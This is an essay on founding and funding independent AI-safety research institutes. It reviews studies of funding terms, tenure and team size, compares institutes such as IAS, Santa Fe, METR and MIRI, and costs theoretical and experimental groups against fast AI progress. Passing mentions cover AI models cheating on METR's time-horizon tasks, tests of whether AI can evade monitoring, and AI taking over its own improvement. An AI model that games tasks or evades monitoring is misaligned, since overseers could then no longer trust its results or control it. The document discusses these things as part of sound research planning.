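Critics say these institutes belong to a small community that funds, staffs and praises itself. METR's own disclosures, which Gyges quotes, partly support this view. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR has worked from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with ties like these would often have to withdraw from an audit. People with a financial interest in Anthropic have also paid for a good part of the research on whether companies like it are dangerous. Tallinn led Anthropic's first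 large investment round in 2021, Moskovitz joined it, and FTX invested $500 million in the company the next year.

This does not show that the research favours Anthropic. MIRI, which took money from the same circle, wants all such companies to stop, and METR told readers that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold the company said it had not. A shared assumption would be harder to notice than favouritism. If nearly everyone in the field believes that AI could soon escape human control, a reviewer from the field will check the steps of an argument but may never question that belief. Reviewers at a general computer science conference are more likely to question it.

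Defenders of the institutes reply that ordinary peer review is too slow. METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after the work ended. A journal might have taken a year, and by then the company would have replaced every model in the assessment. Others also check the institutes' work. Companies dispute findings they think are wrong, rival evaluators test the same models, and bloggers such as Gyges and Mowshowitz examine the terms of each agreement within days or weeks.

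These checks work well when the evidence is public. Anyone with enough money can repeat a time-horizon test on a released model and see whether METR counted the cheating fairly. The checks work much less well for the assessment of Anthropic's research, where critics can argue only about the conclusions, and they could hardly work at all for MIRI's secret research. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related complaint in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Giving two teams from different backgrounds the same confidential evidence and having them report separately would be a fairly cheap way to find out how much the circle matters.

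## What studies of funding, tenure and team size show

The Institute for Advanced Study, Santa Fe and Perimeter have all done well, but their histories can't show that independence was the reason. Institutes like these choose people who would probably have succeeded anywhere, and little has been written about institutes that failed early. Economists and sociologists have tried to avoid these problems by comparing scientists who worked under different terms but were otherwise alike.

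### The trouble with success stories

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. By 1984 it was working, and the reviewers wrote that they were "glad that you didn't follow our advice". He shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007 (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009, *Incentives and Creativity*).

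A funder can't conclude from this that scientists should ignore their reviewers, because others must have risked a grant in the same way and failed, and few people tell their stories.

Forgotten institutes cause the same problem. Suppose donors set up 40 institutes with patient, generous funding and four of them flourish. A historian who studies only those four will find patient, generous funding every time, but the other 36 had it too. One European project had a similar design. It chose 20 highly creative research groups from more than 400 nominations, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Its paper, *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research*, linked creative work to small groups and stable sponsors. But all 20 cases were successes, so they can't show whether small groups and stable sponsors are any less common among mediocre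 laboratories.

The choice of people matters just as much:

gap between members and others = effect of the institute + gap that would have existed anyway

If an institute's members each write five important papers in a decade and other physicists each write one, the difference is four papers per person. But if the members would each have written four at a university, the institute added only one paper per person. The hard part is estimating what they would have done elsewhere.

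### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known study concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy private funder of biology. The institute typically appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction freely and usually renews them at least once. If it doesn't renew them, it keeps funding them for two more years. A standard NIH grant funds a specific project for three to five years.

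Azoulay and colleagues took 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared them with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed federal grants. The Hughes group had the stronger record at the start, so the economists estimated each scientist's chance of appointment, p, from highly cited papers, federal funding, career age, type of laboratory and other facts. Each prize winner then counted in proportion to

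weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

A prize winner with an even chance of appointment has a weight of 1, and one with a 10 percent chance has a weight of one-ninth. The economists dropped four Hughes investigators who were too outstanding to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. For most measures they also compared the change in each scientist's output, so any fixed difference in talent would cancel out.

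| Papers after appointment | Hughes investigators compared with similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39 percent more |
| Papers in the most cited 5 percent | 55 percent more |
| Papers in the most cited 1 percent | 96 percent more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work | 35 percent more |

The last row shows that the Hughes investigators had more flops. If the institute had simply picked better scientists, they should have had fewer. The Hughes investigators also moved further from their old subjects, judging by the keywords on their papers. The two groups' output was about the same for three years, and the gap opened only after four or five, so a funder who checked at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit.

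The main weakness is that the institute's judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to branch out anyway. The investigators also had more money than scientists on NIH grants, and published no more papers per dollar. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, suspects the reported effect is too good to be true. The economists were unsure whether the programme would work on a larger scale, and Azoulay has since doubted that government should pay to expand independent labs.

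The larger problem for anyone founding an institute is that Hughes investigators stay at their universities, so the study compares two kinds of funding, not two kinds of host. Renewal also depended on outside experts' review of each scientist's five best papers. About 15 percent of the scientists lost their appointments after the first term, and 28 percent of those who stayed lost theirs after the second. The results support long-term funding combined with demanding review, which is different from a permanent post without duties.

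### After a medal and after tenure

Mathematicians who win a Fields Medal have little need to build their reputations further. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared winners with similarly brilliant contenders who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards, the winners published less and started working on unfamiliar topics.

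Richard Hamming did not have this kind of comparison to support his complaint about the Institute for Advanced Study. The result partly supports him, since success does seem to reduce output. But learning a new subject takes time, and a mathematician who stops writing papers to do so has not obviously been ruined. The medal also brings fame, invitations and job offers as well as freedom, and their effects are hard to separate in this study.

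Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 American professors in 15 fields for five years before and after tenure. Publication rates rose steeply and peaked, on average, the year before tenure. They then stayed high in laboratory sciences but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. About two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic after tenure, though almost all kept an old one. Their papers after tenure combined earlier work in more unusual ways, but a smaller share ranked among the most cited 5 percent for their subfield and year.

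The comparison groups included graduates of similar doctoral programmes who had not received tenure, had moved to Europe or had joined American government organizations such as national laboratories. None showed the same sharp break in output, so the tenure deadline seems to matter, although Tripodi and colleagues call their findings correlational. Universities promote people who have recently had hits, so some decline in hits would probably follow even if tenure changed nothing. The rise in novelty was also gradual, with no obvious jump at tenure.

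The difference between fields is relevant to Richard Feynman's worry about professors without students. Laboratory scientists usually work with doctoral students and postdocs, who help them keep publishing, while mathematicians depend more on their own ideas. But the professors in the study all worked at universities, so it can't show how the mathematicians would have done at an institute with no teaching.

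### Small teams and large ones

Founders of small institutes have often been able to cite Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which Nature published in 2019 under a similar title. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. For papers, they used a disruption index that depends on what later authors cite:

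disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. A score near 1 means the paper has replaced the work it built on, and a score near −1 means it has developed that work.

Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Lone authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72 percent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. About two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared papers by the same author and accounted for subject. However, small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. That might be because reviewers prefer safe proposals, or because a team with a grant feels bound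 to do what it proposed.

In October, Huang and Xie (2026) argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the result comes mostly from the index. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer list makes it more likely that a later paper will cite one of them, which raises B and R. When they randomly deleted references until large and small teams had lists of similar length, the pattern reversed. They then built a new index by scoring each paper against one reference at a time and averaging the scores. On this index, disruption rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also identified papers behind Nobel Prizes and other honours far better than the old one.

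Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu had also led the original study. Their best point is that, on the new index, a paper with 1,000 citations cannot get a negative score against any reference with 500 or fewer. Most references have far fewer citations than that, so a highly cited paper will usually look disruptive whatever its contribution. The old index classed 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers as developing earlier work, and the new index classed 106 of those as disruptive. One of them confirmed and extended another team's creation of an exotic state of matter, and its score went from −0.55 to 0.61.

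This also makes the new index's success at identifying prizewinning papers weaker evidence that it measures disruption. If the index tracks fame, it will pick out those papers whether or not they disrupted anything. Huang and Xie could check this by testing whether plain citation counts identify prizewinning papers equally well.

But the reply only partly supports the original claim. Among papers with equally long reference lists, Lin and colleagues found that larger teams were more likely to produce work that strongly developed earlier ideas. That doesn't show whether small teams are more likely to produce the most disruptive work, which is what a founder wants to know. Until someone settles this, the claim that small teams disrupt is a poor reason to keep an institute small. The number of authors on a paper also doesn't measure the size of their employer.

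### Organizations with repeated discoveries

The sociologist Rogers Hollingsworth studied whole organizations. His *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (2002) draws on case studies of major biomedical discoveries in about 200 organizations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. He identified major discoveries mainly by whether they had won, or nearly won, a major prize. He also studied a control group of respected organizations that had rarely made such discoveries.

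He found that the successful organizations tended to control their own appointments, change direction quickly and bring people from several fields into frequent contact. Sharp divisions between departments and heavy bureaucracy hindered success. Too wide a range of fields also hindered it, because people in very distant fields could not talk to one another usefully.

Rockefeller University in New York had the most discoveries. It began in 1901 as an independent institute, and its founders refused any formal link with a university. It hired scientists who could work across fields and did not organize them by academic discipline. But four of the six organizations with the most discoveries were universities or parts of universities: Cambridge, Caltech, Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences, and the Johns Hopkins medical school. The other two were Rockefeller and the Institut Pasteur in Paris.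 A university can evidently have the qualities Hollingsworth admired, at least in some departments and periods.

His control group makes this work much better than a collection of success stories. But the control group also consists of organizations with high reputations, so it leaves out institutes that closed after five years. Observers also see qualities such as good leadership more easily in an organization they know has succeeded. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Hollingsworth went on to recommend more than two dozen small, autonomous institutes next to American universities, with Santa Fe as one of the models. That is a reasonable experiment, but his list of six does not show that such institutes do better than good universities.

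### The missing comparison

No good study seems to have compared scientists who moved to independent institutes with similar scientists who stayed at universities, or properly measured how a year at an institute for advanced study affects its visitors. The tenure study comes closest because it includes scientists in government laboratories, but only as a comparison group for professors.

The institutes could help fill this gap. Perimeter turns away more than a thousand applicants for each intake of postdocs. If it kept the reviewers' scores, economists could compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, who should be nearly identical. They could not do this with Howard Hughes investigators, because the judges gave letter grades and had no fixed cutoff. The Foundational Questions Institute has already gone further by using a lottery to choose among acceptable applications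 for small grants. Once one allows for each applicant's odds, the winners and losers differ mainly by luck, though a grant of $15,000 or less may be too small to have a measurable effect.

### How much applies to AI risk

Researchers take up new subjects when their jobs do not depend on their next few papers, and this is the finding most likely to apply in other fields. Similar patterns appear among biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Fields medallists and newly tenured professors in many fields, and the reason has little to do with biology or mathematics. An AI safety researcher on a two-year contract faces the same pressure to publish low-risk work.

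The size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over to AI safety research. Capecchi could find out within four years whether his method worked, because he could test it on cells. Researchers studying how to control AI systems far more capable than today's have no such test. The Hughes study also found that freedom produces more failures. A failed experiment in biology mostly wastes time and money, but an AI company might rely on a safety method that nobody has noticed is wrong. The outside reviews that came with Hughes money may therefore matter even more in this field than the freedom did.

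Citations are also a poor measure of work meant to prevent a harm. If a precaution works, the harm does not occur, and it is hard to prove that it would have occurred otherwise. A proposal that persuades a government may get few academic citations, and a widely cited paper might help someone build a more dangerous system. MIRI's secret research could not be cited. A better study would record what each group predicted and recommended at the time, then have outsiders check years later which predictions came true and which recommendations companies or governments had adopted.

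## How the cases compare and what they suggest for research on advanced AI

In this table, the cost per researcher is a year's total spending divided by the number of researchers, so it includes buildings and administration.

| Case | Money and how long it lasts | Yearly cost per researcher | Employment | Who sets the agenda | Tie to universities | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
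| Institute for Advanced Study | Permanent endowment, plus gifts | About $410,000 | Permanent professors, visiting members | The professors | A university next door, with no control | Permanent staff stall |
| Santa Fe Institute | Irregular gifts and short grants | About $550,000 | Limited terms; other employers pay most of the scientists | The scientists, with some pull from sponsors | More than 100 external faculty | Large gifts stop |
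| Perimeter Institute | Endowment, plus public grants of two to five years | About C$310,000 | Tenured professors, independent postdocs | The researchers | Cross-appointments and joint degrees | A public grant lapses |
| Vector, Mila and Amii | Public agreements of about five years, plus sponsors | Universities pay basic salaries | University professors | Professors, within government targets | Universities employ the professors | Commercial work crowds out the rest |
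| FQXi | Patrons' grants, a few years at a time | Most rounds averaged $73,000 to $106,000 a grant | Part of a professor's time | FQXi picks the theme | Universities host the research | The patron leaves |
| Focused research organizations | Donations for three to seven years | About $350,000 | Temporary and full-time | Founders and funders agree on one goal | Optional | Nobody adopts or maintains the tool |
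| X-Labs | Federal money for under seven years | Not yet known | Full-time senior staff | NSF picks topics and negotiates milestones | A university may lead at first | NSF ends the award |
| Whitehead Institute | Endowment, patents and grants | About $4.8 million per laboratory head | Members with MIT faculty posts | The members | Joint appointments | The department's veto narrows hiring |
| MIRI | A few donors | No comparable figure | Its own staff | Its leaders | Few | Outsiders cannot check the work |
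| METR | A few donors | No comparable figure | Its own staff | METR, where companies allow access | Few | A company withdraws access |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Donors, through Oxford | No comparable figure | Contracts of two or three years | The researchers | Part of Oxford | The host withdraws |

These costs are only roughly comparable. The figure for the Institute for Advanced Study is too low because many members stay for just a term. Santa Fe's is too high because its spending also covers about 1,000 visitors whom the calculation leaves out, and Whitehead's includes the cost of whole laboratories. Even so, theory is more expensive than it looks, since a year of a scholar's time in Princeton costs more than a year of an engineer's in an FRO.

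### What the successful institutes share

Princeton, Santa Fe, Perimeter and Whitehead are the clearest successes. All four control their own payrolls and let their scientists choose their own problems. Each also relies on universities for something it cannot supply itself, such as secure jobs for Santa Fe's external faculty or degrees for Perimeter's students.

These conditions don't guarantee success. FHI's researchers chose their own problems and worked within a famous university, but they could not control hiring. MIRI controlled its hiring, but its main new line of research still largely failed.

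The four institutes differ most over permanent jobs. The Princeton institute gives about 25 professors posts for life, Santa Fe gives nobody tenure, and both have lasted more than 40 years. All four regularly take in younger people who leave after a few years. A new institute could sensibly start with a handful of long appointments and many short ones, because it can add permanent posts later but can't easily remove them.

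A single family or businessman started each of Princeton, Perimeter and Whitehead, but none of them still relies on one donor. Whitehead's income is the most diversified. According to the Whitehead Institute's *Financial Summary* (2025), it spent $114.7 million and took in $128.4 million, of which 41 percent came from intellectual property, 22 percent from investments, 17 percent from companies and foundations, and only 11 percent from federal grants. Its intellectual property income is unsteady, having grown from $37.7 million to $53.1 million in a year, and could shrink as fast. Whitehead's other income would have covered about two-thirds of its costs.

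An institute that studies AI risk is unlikely to own patents like these. If it did license inventions to AI companies, it would have a conflict of interest to explain.

### Autonomy, money and prestige

Founders usually want money, scientific standing and control over their own work, but an institute can have one or two of these without the rest. FHI had £13.3 million from one grant and could not spend much of it, because Oxford controlled its hiring. Santa Fe began with a Nobel laureate among its founders, and 90 percent of the scientists it invited to its first workshops accepted, but its budget the next year was $83,000. MIRI set its own agenda for 16 years before it published the paper that won over an outside reviewer. FQXi can still pick any theme it likes and has more than 350 members, but its 2024 revenue was less than one of its typical grants.

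The institutes mostly got their prestige from researchers who brought it with them. Einstein had won his Nobel Prize a decade before he joined the institute in Princeton, and David Baltimore had won his before he became Whitehead's director. Mila had Yoshua Bengio, and Perimeter's first recruits were already well known in rival camps of quantum gravity. METR is a partial exception, since its time-horizon measure did much to build its reputation.

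A founder should secure control over hiring before the other two, because an institute that can hire freely can use its money to gain prestige by recruiting one or two people whom other scientists already trust. The drawback is that such people made their names in established fields and may steer the institute back towards those fields.

### Which form suits which work

Conceptual research, such as working out what it would mean for a very capable AI system to be safe, best fits a small independent institute with a block grant or an endowment, because nobody can write milestones for it and it needs little equipment. The strongest alternative is a tenured university post with a chair grant, as David Duvenaud has in Toronto. That costs a donor far less and comes with students, so it is the better choice for anyone a department wants to hire. An institute is worth the extra money for people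 with no obvious department, and for questions that several of them need to argue about for years. The institute should also pay outsiders to review its work.

Experiments on AI models suit an independent nonprofit with several donors, five to ten years of funding and written agreements on access to the models. But an AI company's own safety team can study a model throughout its training, has far more computing power and can offer researchers shares, so it will probably do better at inventing training methods that make models safer. The nonprofit is the better choice when the company would dislike one of the possible answers, for example that a model is too dangerous to release. It also has an advantage in work on models that anyone can download, because it needs nobody's permission to run the experiment or publish the result.

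An FRO is the natural choice for public tools and datasets, since the product is definite and the engineers can leave when they finish it. A permanent institute is the main alternative, and is better whenever the tool has to change with each new model. Tests for whether AI can evade monitoring, for example, may be out of date within a year, while a secure chip design might stay useful for much longer. The two forms can also work together if a permanent institute agrees, before the FRO opens, to take over what the FRO builds.

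Policy advice must be timely, and officials need to believe that the adviser is not speaking for a donor. A small independent institute with fellowships, like GovAI, can give advice quickly. A university centre is slower but more credible, because a tenured professor does not depend on people who have invested in AI companies. The independent institute still seems better for advice on a bill due for a vote in three months. To be as credible as the professor, it would need donors from outside the small group who now pay for most of the field, and it should refuse money from the companies it wants governments to regulate.

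### Two budgets for 25 people

Experimenters cost much more than theorists, mainly because AI companies compete harder to hire experimenters. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement lists a salary of $286,000 to $503,000 a year, and another METR advertisement lists a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000. FAR.AI, also an AI safety nonprofit, pays less. In May the job board Jobera (2026) listed a research lead there at $170,000 to $270,000 and a recruiter at $110,000 to $140,000.

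Each institute in the table has 20 researchers and five support staff.

| Yearly cost | Theoretical ($ million) | Experimental ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Support staff | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Premises, insurance and accounting | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Travel and meetings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Extra security | 0 | 0.5 |
| Computing | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6.2 | 13.9 |

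The theoretical institute pays six senior researchers $240,000 each, the middle of Santa Fe's range, and 14 fellows $100,000 each. The Institute for Advanced Study spent $14.1 million on stipends in 2025, or about $70,000 per fellowship, but the figure here is higher because a fellow who stays all year needs more. The rates for benefits (37 percent of salaries in its four schools), travel (about $25,000 per scholar) and computing (about $9,000 per scholar) also come from the Institute for Advanced Study's accounts.

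The experimental institute pays its researchers $350,000, the middle of the lower METR range. Benefits are a smaller share of high salaries than of low ones, because health insurance costs about the same for everyone. METR's *Careers* page lists insurance, catered meals and a retirement contribution of up to 8 percent of salary, and a reasonable guess is that benefits total 25 percent of salary. The costs of premises and security are also guesses.

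Computing is the least certain item. The budget assumes that the institute rents 100 advanced AI chips all year at $3 an hour:

100 chips × 8,760 hours × $3 = $2.6 million

The price is illustrative, and the number of chips matters more. An institute that tests finished models might need no chips of its own if companies lent it computing, while one that trains models could easily use 1,000. The next table gives the capital each version needs. The endowment pays out 4.5 percent a year, and the spend-down fund earns 4.5 percent above inflation and lasts ten years.

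| Institute | Yearly budget ($ million) | Endowment ($ million) | Ten-year fund ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 6.2 | 138 | 49 |
| Experimental, borrowed computing | 11.3 | 251 | 89 |
| Experimental, 100 chips | 13.9 | 309 | 110 |
| Experimental, 1,000 chips | 37.6 | 835 | 297 |

A donor could use the same capital to run the 100-chip institute for ten years or to endow a theoretical group of about 20 people. Each extra $1 million a year of computing adds $22 million to the endowment needed, but about $8 million to the ten-year fund. With 1,000 chips, computing would be 70 percent of the budget, and the endowment would have to be about two-thirds the size of the Princeton institute's. Renting those chips for a year would use up most of the $30 million that LawZero started with.

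Pay affects the smaller version's budget more than computing does. If the institute paid its researchers $220,000, the middle of FAR.AI's range for a research lead, it would save about $3.3 million a year, which is more than its 100 chips cost, but it would also lose more people to companies.

Both kinds of fund could fall short. Trustees who must spend everything within ten years should avoid risky investments, and if their returns only matched inflation, the 100-chip institute would need $139 million. An endowment is at risk if costs rise faster than general inflation. Spending at the Institute for Advanced Study rose by 22 percent in 2025, and employee benefits accounted for more than half of the increase.

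Endowing computing makes little sense because nobody knows how many chips a useful experiment will need in 2040, or what they will cost. A founder could instead endow a few salaries and either raise money for computing a few years at a time or borrow computing from a government. Companies will lend it too, as OpenAI does to Transluce, but a company that the institute is assessing could then stop the experiments by withdrawing the loan.

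### Spending fast or lasting

Founders build endowments to last for decades, and AI is changing much faster than that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours where a computer can check the answer. If the trend continued, growth would be

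growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

That is a tenfold increase in a year. A three-year grant would cover ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024, by which time a model could do tasks that take a person about 14 working years. After ten years and 33 doublings, the tasks would take a person more than 200 billion hours, which is so absurd that nobody should extend the trend that far. But even if the trend lasts less than ten more years, a founder has reason to worry about a 50-year plan.

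People who favor spending quickly can point to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can fully take over its own improvement. If that is roughly right, a safety result in 2028 is worth far more than one in 2040, which may come too late to matter. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks full automation of AI research is closer than it had seemed, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it.

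If time is short, donors have a strong reason to prefer a fund that spends quickly. With $110 million, an endowment would spend about $15 million in its first three years, and a ten-year fund about $42 million. After allowing for inflation, the endowment would take 28 years to match the ten-year fund's total spending. A donor who chooses an endowment is therefore betting that research in the 2050s will still be worth paying for.

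There are good reasons to doubt the short timetable. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges widely, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task length is 33 times what OpenAI sees internally and 41 times what Google sees.

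These gaps are large, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would by itself mean a delay of only about 18 months, and a factor of 41 about 19. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. If that continues, the delay could be many years. Five months of data from one company is too little to settle the question, but the figure is well worth tracking for another year.

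Lasting institutions would be useful even if AI advances quickly. Companies will presumably keep releasing new models, and someone outside those companies will have to test each one. An evaluator also needs years to earn trust, build secure systems and learn which of its methods fail. Public funders such as UKRI want three years of accounts before they will treat a new institute like an established one. If advanced AI arrives soon, governments may need independent experts most in the years just after, when a fund that had spent all its money by 2029 would no longer exist.

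Fast spending also has practical limits. Good researchers with relevant experience are scarce, and an institute that triples its budget in a year will make some bad hires. Someone with a secure university job may not leave it for a fund that will close in three years.

A ten-year fund with a review halfway through seems the best compromise for most new institutes in this field. The donor should hand over all the money at the start, as Lazaridis had largely done before his company's shares collapsed, even though the institute will spend it gradually. After five years, the $110 million fund would still hold about $61 million. The trustees could spend the rest at once if AI had moved as fast as Mowshowitz fears, or, if progress had slowed, turn it into an endowment that paid for about 11 theorists and support staff indefinitely. An endowment from the beginning is easier to justify for conceptual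 research than for experiments, because the costs are lower and easier to predict.

### How many people an institute will need

AI that does research could also make these budgets wrong by changing the number of people an institute needs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if progress there has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

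Researchers improve AI mainly by finding better algorithms, and training on more computing improves it too. If the computing grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding those improvements takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

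With the same computing, labour would then have to increase four to nine times, the square of two to three. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff have reported informally. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is better than having ten times the staff because there are no extra people to coordinate.

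If an independent institute got the same help, two researchers could in principle supply as much labour as 20 do now. But it would be rash to plan on that, because Anthropic's staff use internal models that most outsiders cannot get, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. AI also helps less with judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago, so people's advantage in judgement may not last.

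The effect of AI on staffing will therefore differ by type of work. Software engineers at an FRO do much of what AI already does well, and a team that needed 20 people in 2023 might now manage with far fewer. A theorist who proves theorems can also hand much of the work to AI, since a computer can check a proof. A theorist deciding what to prove will get many more suggestions from AI but will still have to work out which are any good. Policy advisers may write reports faster, but officials will still want to talk to a person they know.

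Cotra's formula also suggests that an experimental institute should move money from salaries to computing. If labour and computing matter equally, an institute gets the most research from its budget by spending half on each, however productive its researchers become. The 100-chip institute spends $9.5 million on people and $2.6 million on chips. The same $12.1 million could employ about 16 people and rent about 230 chips, which by the formula would produce about 20 percent more research. The formula describes work on making AI more capable, and some safety experiments need much less computing, so this is only a reason to reconsider the split. AI research assistants also use computing, which strengthens the case for the change.

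An evaluator has a further reason to keep enough human staff. If it relies on a company's model for its research, the company can withdraw the model or raise its price, and the model might be poor at detecting its own faults. METR could reduce these risks by using one company's model to help examine another's, and by having people repeat a sample of the work without AI.

A new institute should be slow to offer permanent jobs for tasks that AI is quickly learning to do, such as writing test software. Two- or three-year contracts suit those tasks better, with a warning that the job may disappear. The few permanent posts should go to people who are good at choosing questions and spotting bad answers. Trustees can approve salaries and computing as a single budget, so that the director can leave a post vacant and rent chips instead without going back to the donors.
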